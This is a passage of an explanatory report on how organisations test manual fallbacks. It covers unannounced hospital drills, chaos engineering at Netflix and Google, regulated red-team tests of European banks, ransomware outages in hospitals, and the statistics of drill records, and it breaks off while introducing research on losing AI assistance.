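Staff also lose patience with drills that lead to nothing. Bentley and colleagues emailed participants about what the hospital had fixed, partly so that they would think the next interruption worthwhile. It would be more dangerous if people began to suspect that any emergency call might be a drill and stopped hurrying. The nurses in Quebec who left when they saw a mannequin had still come to look. None of these studies measured whether frequent drills slow the response to real calls, but a hospital that holds them often could check its own records.

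### Protecting real patients

Drills can harm patients who are not involved in them. *Health and safety considerations for healthcare simulation* (O'Dea, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 publications on the physical risks of medical simulation. The most common concern was that pretend drugs or supplies would be used in real care, followed by the diversion of staff and equipment from patients. Half of the publications were commentaries, guidance or similar pieces, so the review is better evidence of what experts worry about than of how often harm occurs. The usual precautions are to label supplies "Simulation only" or to use real drugs throughout. The Quebec team used real drugs, except for opioids and blood products.

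Sørensen, Østergaard and colleagues (2017) argue in *Design of simulation-based medical education and advantages and disadvantages of in situ* that extra staff must replace anyone who takes part in an unannounced drill, to limit how much it diverts staff from their work. Many hospitals also set no-go criteria for cancelling a drill, such as too few nurses or too many seriously ill patients. In New York, the medical and nursing directors of each area agreed on these criteria before the programme began. Software companies use similar limits when they deliberately break their own systems.

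These rules stop many drills. Sørensen, Østergaard and colleagues cite cancellation rates of 28 to 67 per cent for unannounced drills, based on three studies, and report that the rate seems to fall as a programme matures. The maternity department held five of its 10 planned drills. In the Danish cardiac arrest study, real emergencies interrupted six of the 36. An organisation that needs four drills a year will probably need to schedule six or eight.

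Cancellations also distort the results. If drills go ahead only when a ward is calm and fully staffed, they reveal little about how it would cope on the nights when a real failure would do most damage. Truchot and colleagues acknowledge that they chose quieter moments and may have missed serious threats as a result, though they considered it unethical to do otherwise. Organisers can recover some of the missing information by recording each cancellation and its cause. If a ward calls off three drills in a row for lack of nurses, it may also struggle to staff its fallback in a real failure, although an emergency would get priority for staff that a drill does not.

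Pressure to make drills easier to hold can eventually remove the surprise. Baril and colleagues interviewed 14 people who ran simulations in Canadian emergency departments that had kept them going despite overcrowding. Most of these programmes brought in extra staff recruited beforehand, and teams kept to a regular schedule at less busy times. Almost all told participants something about the case in advance. The organisers defined success largely as consistency and sustainability, which the programmes achieved. The organisers also thought the simulations improved teamwork and found faults. But when a team knows the hour and part of the case, the drill cannot show how the department would respond to an unexpected call.

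## What can be learned from causing failures in live computer systems?

Software companies have learned a lot about their computer systems by deliberately causing failures, but less about their staff. An engineer can make part of a live service fail for one user in a hundred, compare those users with others, and end the failure as soon as it does harm. When companies have also tested staff, by keeping experts away or not telling them what would fail, they have found that people could not locate some plans or reach some managers. But the evidence comes mostly from the engineers who ran the exercises, and they seldom measured how well anyone diagnosed a fault.

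Failure injection means deliberately causing a fault in a working system to see how the system and its staff respond. Many engineers call it chaos engineering.

### From a data centre to a single server

Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, began holding "Game Days" at Amazon in the early 2000s. Staff usually heard a few months ahead that an exercise would simulate the loss of a data centre, but not which one or exactly when. They were supposed to use the time to remove weak points. Robbins's team then cut the power to a real facility. For one exercise he invented a fire to explain why the machines had actually gone down, and organisers posing as workers at the site phoned operations staff with updates.

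Google began its own programme, Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), in 2006. It started with role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, a first-hand account from Google, says the first tests had to be safe and non-disruptive. Some were not very useful, but the tests got teams to take part. The organisers later switched off the servers that held the company's source code, and then a whole data centre, as if an earthquake had struck near headquarters.

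Netflix made the failures smaller and much more frequent. Its Chaos Monkey program shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours. Netflix (2011) compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon, to check that the spare is inflated and that you remember how to fit it. The comparison suits Game Days better, because Netflix wanted its software to recover without help, so that nobody would notice when a server failed at 3 a.m.

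Engineers could know that Chaos Monkey was running, but not which server it would shut down, so they had to prepare all of them. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that every engineer at Netflix came to design for such failures routinely. Netflix also held a monthly exercise, called Chaos Kong, that simulated the loss of an entire Amazon region. It could not switch off Amazon's region, so it redirected users as though the region had failed.

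### One experiment from start to finish

Netflix has a "bookmarks" service that records where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, people should still be able to watch, although they may have to find their place again. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) explains how an engineer would check this. In its example, 180 servers run the program that requests information from the bookmarks service.

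1. **Define normal service.** Netflix counts how many videos start successfully each second, a number that follows a predictable daily pattern.
2. **Predict what will happen.** The engineer expects about as many videos to start with the bookmarks service broken as with it working.
3. **Limit how many users the fault can affect.** The system picks 1 per cent of users at random to receive the fault and another 1 per cent for comparison. Each group gets its own two servers, which is about 1 per cent of 180. All experiments running at once may affect no more than 5 per cent of traffic in any region.
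4. **Inject the fault.** For the first group, every request to the bookmarks service returns an error. The comparison group uses identical new servers with no fault.
5. **Watch.** Netflix's usual monitoring data is about five minutes old, so a faster system reports successes and failures in both groups every second.
6. **Stop if the harm crosses a limit.** The experiment ends automatically if too many users have trouble. Experiments run only from 9 to 5 on weekdays, when engineers are around to help.
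7. **Repair.** The system removes the fault and the extra servers, and compares the groups statistically. Engineers then fix any weakness they have found.
8. **Repeat.** Netflix changes its software and settings hundreds of times a day, so an old result soon loses its value.

Suppose a million people are using the service and each tries to start one video. The experimenters introduce the fault for 10,000 of them and use another 10,000 as a comparison group. If 99.99 per cent of attempts normally succeed, each group should have about one failure. If 500 people in the first group cannot start a video, the prediction was wrong, and the experiment has inconvenienced 0.05 per cent of all users. In a full outage, the same weakness would have stopped 50,000 people from starting a video.

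Choosing the stopping limit is harder than this example suggests. If one viewer in 1,000 owns a particular brand of television, the faulty group will contain about 10 of them. The fault could stop all 10 from watching and reduce successful starts by only 0.1 per cent, which is easy to miss. Counting errors is more sensitive, but a single television that keeps retrying can produce a burst of errors. Netflix had to raise its error limit substantially to avoid these false alarms.

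The automated experiments found time limits that engineers had set wrongly and services that were more critical than their owners had intended. In one test, a delay of about 900 milliseconds left so many requests waiting that the program stopped sending requests and returned its fallback response every time. The remedy was to shorten the time the program waited for each request.

Passing a test did not protect Netflix from a different version of the same failure. One experiment showed that the system coped when one service returned errors. Netflix then had an incident in which all of that service's servers were missing from the directory that other programs use to find them. Its testing tool could not simulate this fault. Casner's pilots had similar trouble with emergencies they had practised in only one form.

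The system also skips experiments that it considers unsafe, such as breaking a service that has no fallback. O'Reilly's *Chaos engineering*, a short book based on Netflix's experience, likewise advises fixing a weakness first if you already know that a test will cause serious trouble. This is sensible, but it leaves the weakest parts of the system out of the record of completed tests, much as hospitals' records leave out the nights when a ward was too busy for a drill. Google dealt with this by letting such services skip the test but counting them as having failed it.

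### Tests of machines and tests of people

Staff have nothing to do in the bookmarks experiment unless it goes wrong. A good result shows that the software can cope, but it is no evidence that people could diagnose a fault or keep the service going by hand. The software's success may even leave them with less practice, which was Bainbridge's worry about automation. Allspaw warns in *Fault Injection in Production* that if software recovers smoothly from injected faults, engineers may not notice the faults and may grow complacent.

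Etsy, an online marketplace where Allspaw ran technical operations, held a Game Day for its new payment system. Engineers listed possible failures, wrote down how the system should respond to them and built in protection. They then caused the failures in the live system, with customer support staff standing by.

The team knew what the test would involve, but some of the results still surprised them. Payments were supposed to go through even if an outside fraud-checking service was unreachable, and they did, but only after 60 seconds, because nobody had set a shorter waiting time. Restoring a damaged database also took longer than expected. The test revealed these problems despite the advance notice because software behaves the same way whether or not its owners expect a test, as long as they don't change it first.

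Advance notice changes how people behave. Allspaw thought companies should review real incidents to learn how engineers work under time pressure in a confusing situation, and said these exercises were not meant to show this. He had already written on his blog, Kitchen Soap (2011), that Game Days don't impose the mental load of a real failure.

### When the experts were missing

Google did try to test its people by barring key staff, specialists and leaders from taking part in DiRT, so that others would have to manage without them. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, said that staff normally knew three to four months ahead which week or month an exercise would fall in, but not exactly when.

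The *Chaos Day Playbook* from Equal Experts, a consultancy, recommends that a team's most experienced engineers design the faults, keep them secret and stay out of reach while their colleagues respond. Their absence shows what only they know, and they also tend to choose realistic faults.

| Exercise | Who knew | What broke |
|---|---|---|
| Google: emergency conference call | Staff normally knew the week or month, but not the exact time. | In the first exercise, one person found the plan and joined the right call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. |
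| Google: long power cut at a data centre | As above. The usual approvers at headquarters were unavailable. | Staff did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure. An employee offered to put a six-figure bill for diesel on a personal credit card. |
| Google: approvals after the "earthquake" | As above. Headquarters was cut off. | The backup approval system worked, but all the critical approvers were at headquarters. They were also the only people who could change who approved what. |
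| Equal Experts: one client's Chaos Day | The team could know the date. Only the engineers who designed the faults knew what would fail. | The team could not repair a fault and had to bring back the engineer who had caused it. |

Google had written plans for the conference call and the emergency spending, so checking the paperwork would have found nothing wrong. The conference call also shows why one drill is seldom enough, since nobody could discover that the line was too small until enough people knew how to join it.

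Some failures came from fallbacks that teams had improvised. During the "earthquake", several teams moved their services from the lost data centre to their own workstations, but this failed because the organisers had also disconnected the headquarters campus. The outage also broke the login system in unexpected ways, which locked most teams out of their computers, and the engineers overwhelmed the cafes when they all went to dinner at once.

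Krishnan also described an exercise that shut down the building housing Google's paging system, so alerts piled up unsent. When the organisers ended the test, some pagers received thousands of messages at once, and nobody could tell the real alerts from those caused by the exercise. Google fixed the problem, but any drill that uses the normal alarm system could cause similar confusion unless its messages are clearly marked.

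The exercises occupied hundreds of staff for several days. They also caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue, even though Google had technical staff review every test, required a plan for undoing it and ran a command centre that could step in. The exercises did not reveal every mistaken assumption. After Hurricane Sandy, Krishnan told Network Computing that the storm had "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

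Dave Rensin, a senior engineering director at Google, went further and proposed tests aimed only at people. Rensin (2019), in *Chaos Engineering for People Systems*, described four that he had run:

- A randomly chosen colleague spends a day at work without answering any work questions. Rensin considers this a better test than a holiday, because people prepare their colleagues for a planned absence.
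- For a week, a fifth of the team wait at least an hour before replying to anything. He warned that a team trying this for the first time would be lucky to last two days.
- For one day, a few people give some answers that are plausible but wrong, and tell everyone the next day which ones they were.
- The company responds to an invented crisis, such as a massive data breach. Hardly anyone knows that it is an exercise apart from the chief executive, someone from public relations, someone from legal and the person in charge of the test.

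In each case, one person can end the test if it becomes too disruptive. The wrong answers most closely resemble a tool that keeps running but becomes unreliable, because they test whether people can check what they are told in another way. Rensin advises the colleagues who give them to warn others that some of their answers will be false, so people know about the test but not which answers to doubt. The invented crisis involves much more deception and raises the same ethical problems as a hospital drill that staff believe is real.

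Rensin called the results hilarious, terrifying and always interesting, but gave no measurements. He was speaking at a conference hosted by Gremlin, which sells software for this kind of testing.

### Surprise by regulation

European banks undergo a more formal kind of surprise test. Hired specialists imitate a cyberattack on a bank's live systems, and the staff who defend those systems do not know it is a test. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how the European Central Bank (ECB) wants authorities and banks to organise these tests. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a European Union law, makes them compulsory for some financial firms. The largest banks, which the law calls significant institutions, must have one at least once every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

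A small group inside the bank, the control team, knows about the test and manages its risks. The testers and the public officials who oversee the test also know, but the defenders do not. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) explains that security staff who knew about a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result. The control team should therefore be as small as possible, and the test should have a codename that does not reveal which bank is involved. If a defender detects the test, the officials can agree to tell that person about it to keep others from finding out.

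The active part of the test should last at least 12 weeks. The European Commission chose this length to give the testers enough time, but it would also make a rumour of the test less harmful, since staff cannot stay on alert for that long.

The tests can crash important systems or expose data, so the bank has to identify and manage the risks throughout. Officials must also approve the main safety measures. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them information or access, with the officials' agreement, to let them try the later stages. The bank can then learn more from an expensive test, but anyone reading the result needs to know where the testers had help, because the defenders may have done well up to that point.

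Afterwards, testers and defenders exchange written reports, replay the attack together and discuss what might have happened if either side had acted differently. Comparing the two reports can show the bank why its defenders failed, which is otherwise hard to tell when a drill hides several things at once.

The ECB does not treat the test as pass or fail. The European Commission also strongly encourages authorities not to let the officials managing a test supervise the same bank during the test. Both choices give staff less reason to hide a bad result. At Y-12, by contrast, the guards' employer had a financial interest in the result.

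These tests measure whether a bank can prevent, detect and respond to an attack. The organisers try hard to avoid a real outage, so the results show little about whether staff could keep processing payments by hand during one. People and systems can also change during the long gap between tests.

### How well the comparison holds

Netflix can introduce a fault for thousands of users and compare them with thousands of others at the same moment, but a hospital cannot run the same shift both with and without a warning of a drill. Landman and colleagues came close to that comparison in a flight simulator, but they could mislead each of their 20 pilots only once.

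Engineers can also reverse many software faults almost immediately. When Netflix ends an experiment, a viewer can usually try again, but a patient who receives the wrong drug during a drill may not recover so easily. Even in software, removing the fault does not always undo the harm, as when Google lost revenue.

Drills for people, unlike automated tests of servers, also need to account for fatigue. Google's exercises ran around the clock for three or four days, and Krishnan said staff showed clear signs of exhaustion by the 72-hour mark. She regarded this as part of the test, because in a real disaster there might be nobody to take over. A one-hour drill is too short to show this exhaustion.

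The biggest difference between testing servers and testing people is that people learn from the test itself and can begin to guess when the next one is due. Equal Experts found that a team is likely to realise what is happening after the first fault on a Chaos Day, and suggests spreading the faults over several days so that people relax in between. At Google, more than 100 people found the emergency plan at the second attempt. This meant the company was better prepared, but the result no longer showed how many would have found the plan without a recent drill.

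Organisations can still copy most of the procedure by writing down a prediction, exposing only a small part of the service, agreeing when to stop, and testing again after repairs. Without thousands of repetitions, however, they cannot be as confident in the results.

Independent evidence for the benefits is also scarcer than the popularity of these methods might suggest. *Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 96 sources and included company blogs and white papers because the practice and most of its tools came from industry. Another review, *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), found many sources on defining normal service and making predictions, but fewer on running experiments in live systems, a central principle of the method.

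The best-known success story lacks a proper comparison either way. On 20 September 2015, an Amazon outage disrupted several companies for hours, while Netflix was down for only a few minutes. Cameron (2018), in *How Netflix Adopted the New Mindset of Software Failure as the Rule*, credits Netflix's failure-testing tools, which include Chaos Monkey. They probably helped, but Netflix had also built its service to run in several regions and move users between them. A company with the same design but without these tools might have recovered nearly as fast, or might have found that its fallback had stopped working months earlier.

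## Does confidence in a manual fallback reflect tested ability?

Confidence in a manual fallback often rests on a written plan, a training record or an easy drill. Two American hospitals that lost all their computer systems in 2016 had recovery plans and complied with the relevant regulations. Yet staff described test results arriving hours late, and nurses said they had received no formal training in working without computers. Other fallbacks have worked well, though mostly for hours rather than weeks. Few studies measure confidence and ability in the same people, so most of the evidence comes from real outages.

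### Asking people and testing them

In a 2025 survey of 500 cybersecurity leaders and staff in the United States and Britain, 94 per cent believed they would be effective in a crisis. Participants in simulated cyberattacks made the right decision only 22 per cent of the time on average. *Cyber Workforce Benchmark Report* (Blythe and Cavalencia, 2025) cites these figures as evidence that confidence exceeds capability.

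The comparison is weaker than it looks. Immersive, a company that sells cyber drills, commissioned the survey, according to Osterman Research's *2025 Cyber Workforce Benchmark Report* (2025). The survey and the simulations were separate exercises, so they don't show whether the confident people were the ones who did badly. Blythe and Cavalencia attribute the 22 per cent in one passage to a crisis exercise with 187 professionals and in another to technical tests at 29 organisations. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many options people had, since guessing among five would be right 20 per cent of the time. The exercises also tested how people respond to an attack, which is a different skill from doing a computer's work by hand.

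In the survey, 85 per cent of respondents felt that their performance in a drill or assessment had met or exceeded their expectations. If those drills were as predictable as many announced ones, their confidence could have come from real but undemanding successes.

Gillen made a fairer comparison by questioning and testing the same airline pilots, whose confidence did not predict how well they flew.

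People are not always overconfident about fallbacks. In a hospital survey in Kenya, *End user experiences of an electronic health records platform*, 95.9 per cent of roughly 460 respondents felt adequately trained to use the electronic record system, but only 27.2 per cent felt that there were policies and procedures for continuing care when it was down. A manager who asked these staff only whether they felt well trained would have missed their low confidence in the fallback.

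Experience of outages does not guarantee preparation either. Dean Sittig, a specialist in clinical computing, led a survey of 50 large American health systems. Relias Media reported that 96 per cent had at least one unplanned outage of their records in three years, and 70 per cent had one longer than eight hours. Yet most had only partly implemented a comprehensive contingency plan. Three institutions said that an outage, planned or unplanned, had injured one or more patients. The organisations surveyed belonged to a group that shares good practice in health computing, so they may well have been better prepared than most.

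### Two hospitals with plans on file

The two hospitals that lost their systems in 2016 belonged to one network in the mid-Atlantic United States. A ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, shut down all the network's systems for about 48 hours, and restoring them one by one took roughly another 48. Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime*, compared the laboratory's paper records from these days with its normal performance a year earlier. They also interviewed 17 doctors, nurses, technicians and laboratory managers.

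The laboratory had practised working without its computers, but the emergency department had still not held a comprehensive drill by the time of the study. This mattered because doctors and nurses kept ordering the full range of tests as usual, and the laboratory could not keep up. A drill inside the laboratory would probably not have revealed the problem unless the organisers had also simulated the flow of orders from other departments.

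Larsen and colleagues report that tests took 62 per cent longer during the outage, an increase of about 20 minutes. The 62 per cent matches the average for the 11 kinds of test that slowed down. Four others were faster, though the hospital had few records of them, and the average of the published figures for all 15 is about 39 per cent. Some important tests slowed much more. Troponin results, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks, took twice as long.

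Even the higher average probably understates the delay, because the measurement ended when a machine printed the result. Someone still had to check the printout for dangerous values and get it to a doctor. Staff were supposed to write down when they did this but rarely did. The interviewees recalled delays of several hours. Their memories are less precise than time stamps, but they include the steps the paper records left out.

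At the second hospital, none of the paper records were complete enough to analyse. Organisations have trouble learning from an outage because the system that normally records how long everything takes has failed.

The interviews also show that a procedure can exist on paper without anyone being able to carry out all of it. Some staff knew only half of the steps and approximated the rest, which caused trouble when the next shift took over. Nurses relied on senior colleagues who had worked before electronic records and who now had to teach everyone else while looking after their own patients.

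Another hospital had delays this long when its computers broke down. *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, an interview study of the breakdown, reports that patients waited six to eight hours for blood results that staff had to process by hand. One staff member described patients sitting on the floor. The hospital also admitted people unnecessarily because it had a four-hour target for emergency patients and lacked the results it needed to send them home.

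### Why nobody notices a fallback decaying

A series of sensible decisions can disable a manual fallback. Sittig told Relias Media that hospitals could afford electronic records partly because they no longer needed the runners who had carried medication orders to the pharmacy. Hospitals also got rid of their fax machines. Each change saved money and made no difference on a normal day. Whoever cancelled the fax contract may never have read the outage plan, which would have looked just as complete afterwards.

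Staff also change, and enough time has passed for Bainbridge's worry about the second generation of operators to have come true. More than a decade ago, Sittig estimated that a third or perhaps half of the nurses at his hospital had never worked without a computer system. Larsen and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of American hospitals with electronic records rose from 72 per cent in 2011 to 96 per cent in 2015. A nurse who qualified in 2015 may now be one of the most experienced people on the ward and still never have run a shift on paper.

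The hardest loss to reverse is the loss of staff. The laboratory in Larsen's study could process about 6,000 tests an hour, of which only 15 per cent, or 900, needed human intervention. If every test needed a person, staff would have to handle nearly seven times as many, and Larsen and colleagues concluded that no hospital could staff or house such an operation. Training cannot solve this, so the only workable fallback is to order fewer tests, which requires doctors in other departments to know about the limit and agree on what to give up. Any organisation that has reduced its staff because a tool does most of the work has the same problem.

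Fallbacks also come to depend on other computers. *When disasters strike the emergency department* describes a 1,065-bed hospital where a faulty component disabled several systems on a Friday morning in January 2018. Staff later discovered that printing and the internal system for alerting employees had also failed, both of which people need when they switch to paper. The hospital closed its emergency department to new patients from 4:30 to 9:30 p.m., for the first time in its history.

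People don't notice when part of a fallback disappears because they don't use it on ordinary days. One remedy is to keep some of the manual work in daily use. Three Swedish emergency departments described in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* normally recorded vital signs and urgent prescriptions on a single sheet of paper before entering them in the computer. Staff have to record some information twice, but if the computers fail, they already know the form, and someone will have noticed if the sheets have run out.

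### Four months without normal systems

Attackers set off ransomware in the network of Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), at about 1 a.m. on Friday 14 May 2021. They had been inside the network for eight weeks. In response, the HSE switched off all its systems, which serve 54 acute hospitals and about 4,000 locations. Its board then commissioned an independent review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021).

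Doctors and nurses lost access to patient records and laboratory systems, and many went back to pen and paper. They also lost email and networked phones, so they used mobile phones, fax machines and in-person meetings. Care continued, but at a much lower level. According to The Stack, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy.

PwC found that the damage was far greater and lasted far longer than the HSE first expected. The response teams could not start with the most urgent systems because nobody had ranked them by importance. The HSE also had almost no documented plans for recovering from ransomware on this scale. It had restored about half its applications after a month, and 1,075 of 1,087 by 21 September.

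Even this pace depended on luck, because on 20 May the attackers posted a key that unlocked the files. Without it, PwC thought, recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer, and the HSE might have lost a lot of data, since it copied its backups to offline tape only occasionally. An organisation that uses the Irish recovery to estimate how long its own fallback must last should allow for the possibility that attackers won't release a key.

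Some of the difficulties would be hard to find in a short drill. A week passed before the HSE arranged clinical indemnity, which covers staff against legal claims, for doctors, nurses and midwives, and few people would raise that issue in the first hour of an exercise. In radiotherapy, staff could do little by hand because Ireland's public departments were largely paperless and modern treatment depends on computers to plan and deliver each dose. The fallback was working equipment at other hospitals, and *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* describes private hospitals as being of major importance during the attack and its aftermath.

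The HSE had also missed a chance to act early. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (Comptroller and Auditor General, 2022) reports that Beaumont Hospital in Dublin noticed malicious activity and alerted the HSE on 12 May, but PwC found that none of the warnings before the attack led to a proper investigation. Drills in working on paper would not have helped the HSE recognise what was happening.

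PwC repeatedly praised the staff and said their efforts helped limit the harm. The praise seems deserved, but it is a poor basis for confidence in a manual fallback. The staff improvised well in a crisis, which does not show that the organisation had a fallback that would work again with fewer or more tired people.

### Fallbacks that worked

When the record system failed one morning in 2024 at Mount Auburn Hospital in Massachusetts, doctors panicked at first and then managed rather well. Sofia Mettler, a trainee doctor there, described the day in a medical journal. According to Joseph, in *No EHR, no problem*, most staff knew how to handle a planned outage of a few hours in the middle of the night. But this one was unannounced and began just as the trainees needed to review their patients, and nobody knew how long it would last.

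The team that draws blood didn't know which patients needed which tests. Trainees could not look up what had happened overnight, so they decided to ask the patients and the nurses who had been with them. Mettler realised that many routine tests were unnecessary and faxed an order for the one she did need. The result came back within an hour, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The system returned around noon, and the missing results did not change her team's plans for its patients.

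Mettler's essay is good evidence that one team coped for a morning, partly because the hospital still had a fax machine. The team also coped by doing less, which works only when some of the usual work can be skipped. The essay is weaker evidence about the hospital as a whole, because it would not include a dangerous result if another team had missed one.

The planned outages that staff were used to would have taught them little about such a morning. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that shut down its system, with notice, from 2:00 to 3:30 a.m., while it had 1,936 inpatients. Doctors issued only 22 prescriptions in that time and had an emergency electronic system for prescribing, so the outage hardly tested manual work.

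An intensive care unit at King's College Hospital in London had a more demanding test when its record system failed without warning for eight hours. Under its plan, staff could read an offline copy of each patient's chart on any networked computer if only the server failed, or print the charts from designated backup machines if the whole network failed. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care*, report that the unit switched to paper and kept its service going.

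Diagnosing the fault delayed them. The network was failing in patches, so it was hard to tell whether the fault lay in the network or the server, and the hospital had no general plan to help. The air traffic controllers faced the same difficulty in November 2026. People who know both fallbacks well can still lose time working out which one they need.

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, also went back to paper briefly in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 18,000 of the group's computers. Staff had to repair each one by hand, which took five to eight minutes, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That adds up to 1,500 to 2,400 hours of work. Managers put sticky notes on the computers to repair first, a crude method that still gave Duke the list of priorities the HSE had lacked. Staff needed the paper fallback only until enough computers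 were working again.

### Two outages in one week

Microsoft's email service failed for almost 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026, and the FAA stopped departures across the United States on the second day. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* points out that nobody has linked either failure to AI. They are still useful examples because they show two different things people can mean by a fallback.

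Organisations that lost email mostly tried to keep working through other channels. ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) collected their announcements. Baltimore told residents that city services were operating normally, although email was slow. A hospital network in Toronto reported no effect on patient care. The UK Supreme Court could not receive email, but its online portal and contact forms still worked.

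These fallbacks worked because they did not depend on what had failed. The organisations issued the announcements themselves during the outage, so the announcements are not a full account of the damage. A day without email is also easier to manage than a day without patient records. Most messages can wait, and Microsoft lost none, although Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) advised people to check that their important messages had arrived.

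Anthropic, an AI company, was among the affected organisations and said the outage had disrupted some services involving its chatbot, Claude. A business could therefore have lost its email and some of its AI help on the same afternoon, and a plan to use one in place of the other would have failed.

The FAA's fallback was to ground aircraft. Roda reports that its backup communications ran on the same network as its main ones, so it had no independent way to keep operating normally. Grounding aircraft kept people safe but caused heavy disruption. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), though it said the stop did not cause all of them.

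Stopping safely is a legitimate fallback, and for some services the best one, but it does not show that an organisation can keep operating. A hospital can turn away ambulances for five hours, as the one in 2018 did, but it must still care for the patients it already has.

Microsoft's failure also shows that a good record can reveal little about a hidden fault. Three separate problems had to coincide, and one had been dormant since an earlier network upgrade. Until another change exposed it, every day of normal service would have looked like further proof that the system was sound.

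### What each kind of evidence can support

Organisations tend to describe plans, exercises and drills alike as evidence that they are ready. They support quite different claims.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Someone has thought about the failure and decided what should happen. | Whether anyone can do it, or even open the plan when the computers are down. |
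| Discussion exercise | The people in the room agree about who does what, and have had a chance to spot contradictions. | Whether the equipment works and whether staff who were not in the room know their part. |
| Announced drill | People who had time to prepare can carry out the fallback at that workload, for that long. | Whether an ordinary shift would notice the failure and cope without preparation. |
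| Unannounced drill | The people who happened to be on duty coped with that failure on that day. | Whether another shift would cope, or the same one with a different fault, more work or a longer outage. |

The two mid-Atlantic hospitals had the kind of evidence in the table's first row for the whole organisation, plus some drills in one department. That may have been enough to satisfy a regulator, but it did not show that the emergency department and the laboratory could work together using paper records.

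### How much twelve good drills prove

An organisation with a fairly unreliable manual fallback could pass 12 out of 12 unannounced drills by luck, so that record alone is not enough to conclude that the fallback is reliable.

Call the chance that the fallback fails on any one occasion *p*. The chance that it passes once is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it passes *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided that the drills are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect another. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

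(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A manual fallback that fails about 22 per cent of the time would still pass 12 drills in a row about one time in 20.

| Drills passed, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at four drills a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 months |
| 4 | 53% | 1 year |
| 12 | 22% | 3 years |
| 29 | 10% | about 7 years |
| 59 | just under 5% | nearly 15 years |

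The 22 per cent bound shows only what the drills can establish by themselves, not how often the fallback is likely to fail. The true rate may be much lower, and an organisation may have other good reasons to think so, such as a simple procedure that staff use every week. With 11 passes and one failure, the upper bound rises to about 34 per cent, so a manager who leaves out a bad drill because "it wasn't a fair test" makes the fallback look a good deal safer than the evidence supports.

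The calculation also assumes that drills resemble real failures, which is usually its weakest assumption. Suppose half of all real failures happen at busy times, but all 12 drills took place at quiet ones. The record then limits the fallback's failure rate to 22 per cent at quiet times but sets no limit at busy times, so the overall rate could be as high as 61 per cent. Even a thousand quiet drills would leave that bound just over 50 per cent. A record of only announced drills has the same problem, since people often perform worse when a failure surprises them.

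Drills are seldom independent either. If the same experienced nurse was on duty for all 12, the organisation has mostly learned about that nurse. People also remember the last drill, so if they pass the next one, that is weaker evidence of how colleagues who missed the last drill would do. The fallback also changes over time. If a hospital has replaced its record system, removed its fax machines or lost many of its senior nurses in the past five years, it cannot simply add this year's passes to those from five years ago.

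Varying the conditions makes a drill record more relevant but leaves fewer drills for each condition. If an organisation divides its 12 drills equally among quiet days, busy days, nights and long outages, and passes them all, it has three passes in each. Three passes leave an upper bound of 63 per cent on the failure rate for that condition. Most organisations will never hold enough drills to bring that figure down to a comfortable level, so they need to record more from each drill than a pass or a fail, such as how long staff took to produce the first paper order.

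## What is known about performance when AI help fails or is removed?

People who solve problems with an AI assistant do somewhat worse once it is removed than people who never had it, at least for the next few minutes. It is less clear whether months of use reduce skill. After they started using AI, doctors in Poland found fewer growths when working without it than they had before, but doctors in Norway did not. Performance can fall much further if the AI keeps running and begins to give bad advice. Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals doing one kind of task, so we can learn little from it about how a whole department would cope.

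### Four ways to lose AI help

In November 2025 an outage at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, disrupted services around the world, including ChatGPT. According to *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), news reports emphasized how heavily workers had come to rely on such tools. People can also lose AI help in other ways, which cause different problems. The examples in the table are invented.

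| Kind of loss | Example | What staff have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Complete loss | The assistant does not respond at all. | Whether to wait or do the work by hand. |
| Slow or rationed service | Each person gets 20 requests a day. | Which tasks most need the help that is left. |
| Forced change of model | The supplier retires a model, and its replacement reads the same instructions differently. | Which of their saved instructions and habits of checking still work. |
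| Advice that gets worse without warning | The assistant answers as promptly as ever, but more of the answers are wrong. | That anything has changed. |

Complete loss of AI help is the easiest failure to notice. Researchers have run controlled tests of complete loss and of worsening advice, but these tests are a poor guide to rationing. People limited to 20 requests a day, for example, can save the AI for hard tasks and stay in practice by doing the easy ones themselves. The tests are also a poor guide to a change of model, after which people may have to relearn the tool rather than manage without it.

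### Losing the assistant partway through

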